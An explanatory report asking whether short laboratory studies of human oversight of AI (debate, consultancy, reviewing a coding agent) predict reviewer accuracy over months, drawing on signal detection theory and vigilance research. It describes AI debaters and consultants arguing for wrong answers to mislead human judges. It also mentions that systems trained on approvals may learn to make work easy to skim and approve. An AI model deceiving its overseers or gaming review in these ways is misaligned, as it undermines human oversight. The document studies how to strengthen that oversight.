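# Do short laboratory sessions of AI oversight predict reviewer accuracy over months of deployment?

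## What does it mean for a short test to predict months of review?

Organisations that use AI systems often have people check the output before anyone acts on it, and they usually judge how good those people are from a short test. Suppose a team tests ten reviewers for two hours. Each reads 100 AI-written summaries of insurance claims, and half the summaries contain an error that the team knows about. The reviewers flag 80% of the faulty summaries (their *hit rate*) and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones (their *false-alarm rate*). The team is satisfied and puts all ten to work for six months. At six hours a day, five days a week, each person will spend about 780 hours reviewing, compared with two hours in the test.

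Whether the test predicted those 780 hours of review involves several questions, and a short test can do well on one and badly on another.

### Why people check AI work, and how

Organizations employ such reviewers partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of oversight as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards, and counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Reviewers are also used because AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can delete files or move money. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list and test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, so agents ask a user for approval as they go. But the European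 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a person to an automated decision does not in itself improve outcomes.

Checking gets harder when the AI system is better at the task than the person checking. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the underlying problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. To study it with the models they had, they used a design called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task where the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the untrusted model, and the experts only mark the results at the end. Scalable oversight is so far mostly laboratory work.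 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production, so evidence about months of real review has to come from other kinds of reviewing.

*Debate* is the best-known of these methods. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument that the debaters chose, and doesn't have to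 think of the passport unprompted. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. They meant debate chiefly for training, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, and a trained system could then answer without debating. People would still have to judge debates for as long as the training needed fresh verdicts.

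*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy* as the comparison for debate. A single adviser argues for one of two answers, with a 50% chance that it is the wrong one, and the judge questions the adviser and then decides. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of argument under either method. By design, the adviser is wrong more often than most AI systems that anyone would deploy. Apart from that error rate, the set-up is familiar, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

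### Level, ranking, trend and method comparison

The team in the example might want its two-hour test to predict the reviewers' *level* of accuracy over the six months, their *ranking*, the *trend* over time, or the *method comparison*, meaning which way of organising the review works better. Level and ranking are easy to confuse because both come from the same list of scores. Here are invented hit rates for three of the reviewers.

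| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour test | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Six months, if everyone slips by 20 points | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Six months, if A and C trade places | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

If all the reviewers become less accurate but keep their order, a manager who used the test to pick the best reviewer still chose well, but one who used it to promise a client that reviewers would catch 80% of errors will break that promise. If A and C trade places, the reviewers can still meet the 80% promise, but the manager who picked A now has the worst of them. The ranking is also uncertain because each reviewer saw only 50 faulty summaries. With so few, chance alone can move a hit rate of 80% by about 11 points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish A from B.

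A short test can predict the trend in reviewers' hit rate correctly but get the level wrong. For example, the hit rate might stay at 80% throughout the two-hour test and at 60% throughout six months of deployment. A test can also get the average level right but miss the trend. The hit rate might average 80% over the six months, as it did in the test, but fall from 90% in the first month to 70% in the last. The team should then base its expectations for the next month on the 70%, not the average.

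To compare two methods, a short test needs to predict even less. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors with debate and 70% with consultancy in the laboratory, and both rates fall by 15 percentage points over months of work. The laboratory scores no longer match reviewers' accuracy, which is now 65% and 55%, but debate still leads by ten points. The gap changes only if the months of work affect one method more than the other. If reading two opposing arguments all day tires people more than reading one, debate might end at 62% and consultancy at 66%, putting consultancy ahead.

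Most debate experiments compare debate with another method. Michael and colleagues, for example, found that judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy. Which method does best can depend on how the methods are scored. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that higher judge accuracy with debate than with consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They propose scoring a method by how much it favours an honest AI system over a lying one. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI arguing for it is truthful, and 0.6 when the AI is lying, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. In their small trial, with a language model as the judge, debate still scored highest, but consultancy did worse than giving the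 judge no help. A team that wants to know whether debate would beat its present procedure therefore needs to include that procedure in the experiment.

### Minutes, sessions and months

Within a session, attention can decline over minutes. Psychologists call a fall in detection during unbroken monitoring the *vigilance decrement*. Over days, reviewers learn with practice how the interface works, what the local rules are and what sorts of mistake the AI system makes. Over months, they may check the system less because it has usually been right, which researchers call *automation complacency*, or become less skilled at doing the underlying task themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities it requires, though theirs is a position paper and relies partly on users' accounts of their own experience. An AI system's performance can also drift after deployment,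 as Gaube and colleagues note, and reviewers then face different errors from those in the test.

A single session can show only the changes that happen while it lasts. Even these are hard to interpret, because fatigue and practice both begin in the first minute. If fatigue lowers the hit rate by six points by the end of two hours and practice raises it by six, the team sees no change and may conclude that neither is having an effect. Over a longer period the team should be able to distinguish the two effects, since rest reverses fatigue but not the gains from practice. The team has to bring the same people back on other days to measure practice, and test them again after weeks of ordinary work to measure complacency.

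Some experiments can't show how a reviewer's accuracy changes even over minutes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and gave each debate judge a single debate, so that no debate could influence the judgment of the next. That is a sensible design for comparing methods.

### Telling ability from willingness to flag

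A hit rate alone is a poor summary of a reviewer, because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the perception of faint signals, splits performance into two parts. Each item strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Faulty items seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. *Discriminability*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, marks how suspicious an item must seem before the reviewer flags it. It is zero when the reviewer draws the line halfway between the averages, and a higher value means fewer flags. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*,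 give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The ten reviewers in the two-hour test had 80% hits and 10% false alarms, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

Now suppose that by the fourth month the hit rate has dropped to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 3%. Then d′ = 0.25 − (−1.88) = 2.13 and c = −½(0.25 − 1.88) = 0.81. The reviewers can still tell good summaries from bad ones as well as before, but they have become more willing to let summaries pass, so training them to spot errors would not help. Quality inspectors in industry often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, so remedies aimed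 at the wrong cause fail.

The percentage of correct decisions doesn't show this distinction either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test. Both have a d′ of 2, but the lower scorer says "yes" far more freely, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The percentage correct also depends on *prevalence*, the share of items that contain an error, which was 50% in the team's test. If prevalence is 2% at work, a reviewer who approves every summary unread is right 98% of the time. Reviewers also tend to adopt a higher criterion when errors are rare, so their hit rate at work may differ from their hit rate in the test even if their d′ stays the same.

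The formulas assume that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty and sound items, and simple flag-or-approve decisions cannot show whether that is true. The formulas also fail when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, which often happens in short tests. For example, a reviewer who catches ten errors out of ten has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of faulty and sound items, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

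### Misses that nobody sees

All of this requires a hit rate, which nobody knows at work. The team could calculate it in the test because they knew which summaries were faulty. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 summaries in an ordinary week are faulty. At the test's rates, the reviewers flag 16 of the 20, along with 98 sound ones. Someone rechecks the 114 flagged summaries and confirms 16 errors, but nobody rechecks the 886 that the reviewers approved. If 40 summaries had been faulty and the reviewers had caught the same 16, the team's records would be identical, but the hit rate would be 40% instead of 80%. The team can know the false-alarm rate fairly well, because it only changes from 10.0% to 10.2% between the two cases.

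Rechecking a random sample of approvals would help find missed errors, but it would take a lot of reading. With four misses among 886 approvals, a second reader would go through about 220 summaries on average for each miss, and might miss it too. Planting known errors in the normal flow of work is a less laborious check. Where the AI system knows more than its reviewers, even a careful second review may not establish whether an approval was correct. Bowman and colleagues say their participants have no straightforward way to be sure that any of their decisions are right. Their design relies on experts or an existing answer key to catch the mistakes before they do harm, but a deployed reviewer may have neither.

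The missing number also matters to theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers guarantees for a person who checks one model's claims, but they depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Both rates must be supplied for each application.

In deployment, reviewers and their managers usually don't know how accurate the reviews are. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could adjust their strategy, and noted that a deployed system might not be able to offer this. A reviewer who approves a faulty summary at work usually hears nothing more about it, so reviewers may learn less from practice there than in the laboratory. The team can count flags, but a change in the count is ambiguous. If reviewers flag 11% of summaries in January and 6% in June, the AI system may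 have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. They also describe how the error could compound if developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, because the system may then learn to produce work that is easy to skim and approve.

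## What have oversight and debate experiments measured, and over how long?

Researchers can measure accuracy in an experiment, whereas in deployment it is unknown, but most experiments on debate and assisted review are short. Many follow each person for an hour or two, and some for only a few minutes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a long test. Its judges together spent more than a thousand hours on the task, roughly 35 to 50 hours each, mostly between November 2023 and January 2024. Each judge therefore worked about a twentieth of the 780 hours that each of the insurance reviewers would work in six months.

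Michael and colleagues collected data for longer, from February to August 2023, but each of their judges saw only about three cases a month. Neither group published judges' accuracy session by session, so readers can't tell whether it changed over time, even from the two studies best suited to showing a trend.

### Reading-comprehension debates, 2022 to 2024

The main debate experiments of these years used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them old science-fiction stories. The judge chooses between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Few people already know these stories, so researchers can make the debaters better informed than the judge just by controlling who reads them.

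In the first experiments, debate did not improve judges' accuracy. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, since the exchange is supposed to be what makes debate useful. For this second experiment, the researchers hired 32 freelance judges, tried them out in a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had five minutes per judgment to search the passage and read excerpts from it, and on some questions they also read the arguments. They were right 75% of the time without the arguments and 72% of the time with both rounds, a difference well within chance.

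The judges earned up to 60 cents for a confident right answer and lost as much for a confident wrong one. They were more confident than expected, so partway through the study Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses to reward abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure. On questions with both rounds of arguments, abstentions then rose from 7% to 22% of judgments, while wrong answers fell from 21% to 13% and right answers from 72% to 65%. The new bonuses had mainly changed how sure judges had to be before answering, much as a reviewer's criterion can move without any change in discriminability. Someone who looked only at the wrong answers would have mistaken this change for improvement with practice.

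In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. The 19 participants, most of them student debaters at New York University, both argued and judged. They completed 250 cases argued by people and 163 argued by GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. If they shared the judging evenly, each person judged about 22 cases in seven months. Cases averaged about 1,000 words but could take days because people took their turns whenever they logged in. In one published transcript, a judge writes "not sure where I was mentally last week" to apologise for overlooking some evidence.

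The participants received an hourly wage whatever their accuracy, and competed on a leaderboard. After each case the judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores log₂(0.5) = −1. A well-calibrated judge can expect −0.47 at 90% confidence and −0.40 at 92%, so another round is worth its cost of 0.05 if it adds even two points of confidence. Judges averaged −0.89 when people debated and −1.24 when a person acted as consultant. By this measure the average consultancy was worse than tossing a coin at the start, even though judges ended up right 74% of the time, because the formula deducts points for extra rounds and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

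Judges still tended to stop too soon. In a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, judges had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round, which their formula left out, discouraged judges from continuing. If people stop early when they judge three cases a month and compete on a leaderboard, a reviewer with a full queue every day has more reason to do so.

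When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate no longer outperformed consultancy. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. Which method worked better therefore depended on how well the adviser could deceive. A deployed AI system may change several times in six months, so a comparison of the methods from the first week could become outdated even if the reviewers stayed the same.

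Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters. For each turn in the final test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. In the final test, each judge had 47 questions to complete over four weeks. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were 60% accurate, compared with 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Letting judges question the debaters during the debate made no difference. To limit learning, Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after the initial training. This makes their set-up closer to ordinary review work than that of Michael and colleagues, who revealed the answer every time.

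### Did the judges get better or worse over the months?

Michael and colleagues' judges met regularly to discuss cases that had gone wrong, and the published notes list tactics they worked out. One was to ask a consultant for the text on either side of a quotation. Another was to ask an AI debater for a summary of the whole story, since the summary might give away the right answer. The group also developed its own norm of ruling firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. A one-hour test would miss this kind of learning, but the researchers did not measure how much it improved accuracy.

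The order in which Michael and colleagues introduced the formats makes it hard to separate the effects of practice from those of the format. They added consultancy only in June 2023 and AI debaters in July, and participants joined and left during the study. Many judges therefore had more experience when they judged consultancies than when they judged human debates. The ten-point lead of debate over consultancy is an underestimate if practice made judges more accurate, and an overestimate if they lost interest over time. The lead remained barely significant (p = 0.049) when the researchers accounted for which judges took part, but their statistical model did not include how many cases a judge had already seen.

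The results also provide little evidence about how the judges rank in accuracy. The two best judges together got all 36 of their human debates right. But if each judged 18, a judge of average accuracy (84%) would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, so it would not be surprising for one judge in a group of 19 to get one by luck.

Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with the same pool of judges before the final test. In every experiment with GPT-4 models, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates where the judge only read the transcript. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every experiment that included both. This is the best evidence so far that one method's advantage over another can last beyond a single session when judges work a few hours a week.

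The steady accuracy is weaker evidence about the judges themselves, because Khan and colleagues changed the questions for each batch, and often the prompts, word limits and debating model too. They were generally making the debaters more persuasive, and their tests with AI judges suggest that this makes judges more accurate. Better debates could therefore have hidden a decline in the judges' attention. Accuracy did drop in the last batch, in January, but the researchers had deliberately used weaker debaters.

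Both groups also examined the wrong verdicts to find their causes, which gives a rough idea of how a loss of attention might affect accuracy. Khan and colleagues attributed 25% of the errors in debates and 11% of those in consultancies at least partly to a judge misreading or overlooking something. Given error rates of 12% and 22%, inattention contributed to wrong verdicts in about 3% of all debates and 2.4% of all consultancies. If months of work tripled both figures and changed nothing else, accuracy would fall from 88% to about 82% with debate and from 78% to about 73% with consultancy, so debate would keep nearly all of its lead.

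Debate's lead over consultancy would change if one method tired judges faster, and the limited evidence suggests that consultancy would. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire from Khan and colleagues, 75% found debates easier to judge, as did Michael and colleagues' judges. But the judges were comparing single cases, and an easy task can become monotonous when someone does it all day.

### Newer experiments in a single sitting

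Later work has mostly studied more people rather than studying them for longer. In a 2025 experiment, Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by whether their beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change were mainstream or sceptical, then showed them debates. Carro and colleagues built on this experiment but chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing, where people's prior beliefs would be weaker. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Debates were at most 600 words long, so reading one took minutes.

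Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Those who started with a false general belief about the topic improved most, from 20% to 44%. In the consultancy group of 80, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the two groups' final scores are nine points apart, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The debate group gained more partly because it happened to start ten points lower.

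| Experiment | Neither method | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The rows differ in more than the method. For example, Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the passage themselves, and Michael and colleagues suggest that such judges may pay little attention to the arguments. If changing the task and the debaters can eliminate debate's advantage in the laboratory, a team should not assume that debate will have that advantage on its own documents, even in the first week.

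Carro and colleagues also analysed only some of their participants, 507 of about 690. They dropped people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and some others at random to balance the groups. These exclusions make sense for measuring how a debate helps someone who reads it. But an employer can't exclude the times when reviewers are inattentive over six months of work, so accuracy in such a study is likely to be higher than in deployment.

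Pooling the verdicts of several judges helped in both of the larger studies. When Carro and colleagues combined their judges into groups of three, majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, though discussion among judges added nothing. Khan and colleagues raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% by weighting up to six verdicts by confidence. Pooling helps because people make different mistakes, so it would help less if reviewers' mistakes overlapped more. That could happen if months of reliable output made all reviewers less careful in the same way, or if they all picked up the same shortcut, but neither study ran under conditions that allowed for this.

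*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a reviewer's ordinary job. Participants decided whether court cases met a list of requirements, with or without recommendations and citations from an AI assistant. Each person had ten minutes for each of 12 cases, so nobody worked for more than two hours. Each group completed 204 evaluations, which implies 17 people per group.

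When time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Real review systems may also let items through by default. But this default makes a tired reviewer who slows down look lenient, because the software records approvals the reviewer never gave. A longer version of the test would need to log unfinished requirements separately.

### "Looks Fine to Me": overseeing a coding agent

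Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to oversee an AI coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a *silent defect* that passed the automatic checks, and one with a visible fault that made the checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

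After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

This upward trend is the clearest that any of these experiments measured, but its cause is less clear. By the second round, everyone had both seen their results and had more practice, and no group practised without seeing results. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Reviewers at work seldom get such a warning, so their first weeks may resemble the first round more than the second.

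In both rounds, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one on about 92% of silent-defect tasks, but their checks were better targeted in the second. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Participants could reveal this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge.

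Dissanayake and colleagues traced where participants went wrong across the 71 silent-defect tasks. In 40 of them, participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. In five cases, therefore, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. All five would look like careful reviews in a log that recorded only whether someone had run a test.

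Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects that they failed to fix (79%). After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Confidence was more informative in debate, where Khan and colleagues found that judges who had only read the transcript were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. A team could therefore send low-confidence debate verdicts to a second judge, but the same rule would let most of the missed coding defects through. In the coding tasks, time was more informative than confidence. Participants spent longer on the silent defects that they fixed (10.8 minutes on average) than on those that they missed (5.8 minutes), and a larger share of that time without typing,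 perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Vigilance may also have faded quickly in this study. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct solution came in between. If this held generally, it would matter a great deal for deployed review, where long runs of sound output separate the failures.

But the second figure comes from six people, and two more fixes among the 11 would have tripled the rate to 27%. Even if every task were independent, the data would fit a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 40%, and the range for the 50% figure would be about 30% to 70%. Participants also did about equally well overall whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure in a round (39% and 40%). That comparison is also hard to interpret, because everyone had already seen a visible failure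 by the second round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and ask for larger and longer studies.

At six to eleven minutes each, the six tasks probably took about an hour. That is long enough for participants to learn that the agent makes mistakes, but too short for them to forget it, as they might after weeks of good results. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, so the laboratory may make people look less careful than they would be with their own code. A short test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how careful reviewers would be in deployment.

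### Why AI judges can't fill the gap

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges in debate experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that human labels are expensive, but adds that machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges.

Adding more decisions to these experiments does not make them a longer test, however, because the AI judge doesn't change between decisions. It reads each transcript and returns a verdict using the same fixed weights, with no record of earlier transcripts, so even its 10,000th verdict can't reflect fatigue, practice or habituation. Carro and colleagues also ran their commercial models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output, so running their experiment every day for six months would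 largely reproduce the first day's answers.

Some results with AI judges resemble human changes over time. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds. The model had difficulty with the longer text, but unlike tiredness, this would not carry over to the next debate. They also found that including up to four worked examples in the prompt improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points. This is a little like practice, except that the researchers supplied the examples and could remove them.

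In principle, researchers could train a model to imitate how people judge. Khan and colleagues tried something similar with 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates. Training GPT-3.5 on the right answers improved it as a judge, but training it to copy human reasoning made it worse. Even a perfect imitation would not help with the question of duration, because training it would require records of people judging for months, which would themselves reduce the need for the imitation.

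AI judges also don't reliably predict how people perform in a single session. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate made human judges more accurate and raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people judging debates were underconfident, while AI judges were overconfident. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using AI judges, found that debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when the debaters had no private information. That result is evidence about debate as a way of supervising with weaker models, but a team planning human review would have to test it with people.

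AI judges are useful for testing many designs cheaply, so that researchers can reserve scarce human hours for the most promising ones. Researchers can also use them to see how a method performs as the system under oversight gets stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which the success rate of every method tested fell as the capability gap between overseer and system grew.

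### How long the experiments lasted

The table compares the human experiments with six months of the insurance reviewers' work. At 50 summaries an hour, the pace of their test, each reviewer would make about 39,000 judgments in that time. No experiment had people review full-time for even a week or retested them after months of ordinary work. The researchers also showed their judges wrong answers far more often than most deployed systems would.

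| Experiment | People judging | Cases each | Judging time each | Calendar span | Changes that the design could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 | not reported | up to 5 minutes per judgment | several rounds, dates not reported | practice between rounds, mixed with a change in bonuses |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | about 22 | not reported | 7 months | practice at occasional judging, mixed with changes of method |
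| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 47 in the final test, up to about 300 in all | roughly 35–50 hours | about 11 weeks | practice or boredom at a few hours a week, mixed with changes of debater |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 1 | minutes | one sitting | none |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | about 34 | 12 | up to 2 hours | one sitting | fatigue or practice within two hours |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 6 | probably about an hour | one sitting | practice and feedback within about an hour |
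| *Insurance reviewers (invented example)* | 10 | about 39,000 | 780 hours | 6 months | fatigue, practice, complacency and loss of skill |

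## Does the loss of attention found in laboratories appear in real work?

None of the debate experiments tracked how accuracy changed over a working session. Psychologists have done this for other monitoring tasks since the 1940s, and regulators have acted on the results. European airport security staff, for example, may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. If people who review AI output lose attention just as quickly, a two-hour test should capture most of the loss, but it could underestimate their accuracy at work if the loss arises mainly in laboratories.

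### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task he built to imitate the operators' work. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report its rare jumps of two steps at once. During a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Mackworth recommended that people do such work for no more than half an hour at a time.

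In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the observers' decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. The steep early drop is a group average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals' results rarely follow the group's smooth curve. A manager therefore could not use a fall in a team's average hit rate to judge how fast any one reviewer was declining.

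Later researchers tried to establish which tasks cause the decline. In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman, people listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to decide. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups. Discriminability (d′) fell only among people who had to compare from memory at the faster rate, and Parasuraman's survey of earlier studies was consistent with this result.

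See and colleagues (1995) found that the problem was more widespread. They collected 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and, for each, divided the fall in discriminability between the first and last periods by a measure of the scores' ordinary scatter. The average was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some fall. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the averages by type of task. The 45 conditions that combined fast presentation, comparison from memory and simple sensory signals averaged 0.72, as Parasuraman's rule predicts. But seven conditions with slow presentation and no comparison from memory averaged 0.91. Faster presentation increased the predicted loss for some combinations of task and signal and slightly reduced it for others, so no single feature of a task reliably predicts whether discriminability will fall.

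### Three ways to miss more errors

A hit rate can fall because discriminability drops, the criterion rises, or the reviewer lapses and lets some items through without really looking at them. The table starts with the insurance reviewers' test scores and lowers their hit rate to 70% in each of these ways.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
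| Worse at telling good from bad | 70% | 17% | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| Stricter about what to flag | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| One item in eight passed without looking | 70% | 8.8% | 1.88 | 0.42 |

The false-alarm rate distinguishes the first two causes because it rises in one case and falls in the other. Lapses are harder to identify. The reviewer in the last row lapses on one item in eight and judges the rest as well as before, with the same criterion, but the missed errors lower the calculated discriminability and raise the calculated criterion.

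Psychologists have argued since 1963 over the main cause of the decline in detections during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became stricter about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, concluded that people became less able to detect it. By 1977, John Swets judged that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline, and that d′, a measure of the ability to detect signals, fell by about 20% in the studies where it fell significantly. A later review by See and colleagues suggested that falls in d′ were much more common.

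Klein and Feltmate explain that researchers have recently challenged this conclusion too, partly because observers in many vigilance studies raise very few false alarms. Suppose an observer with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% becomes stricter, and their hit rate drops from 80% to 70%. If d′ stays the same, the false-alarm rate should drop to about 0.2%. In a block of 200 harmless items, the expected number of false alarms would then drop from one to about 0.4. A researcher who happens to count one false alarm in a block before the change and one in a block after it will calculate that d′ has fallen from 3.4 to 3.1, even though it hasn't changed.

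McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated all three causes by plotting the chance of a "yes" response against signal strength. A stricter observer needs a stronger signal before responding, which moves the whole curve sideways. Lower discriminability makes the curve less steep, and lapses lower its ceiling, because an observer who isn't looking misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes over time, but according to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same approach have confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

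A team could apply the same idea to AI-written summaries by including a few errors that anyone reading the summary would notice, such as a claim for the wrong person. If reviewers start to miss these errors late in a session, they have probably stopped reading some summaries properly.

### Exhaustion, boredom or saving effort

Researchers dispute the causes of the decline as well as its form. One theory is that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so people should become slower and less accurate, especially when items arrive quickly. Another is that the work is too monotonous to keep people's attention and their minds wander, so the decline should be worst when little is happening. Experiments support both theories. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study in which performance declined when mental load was low or high, but not when it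 was intermediate. Other studies have not always replicated this result.

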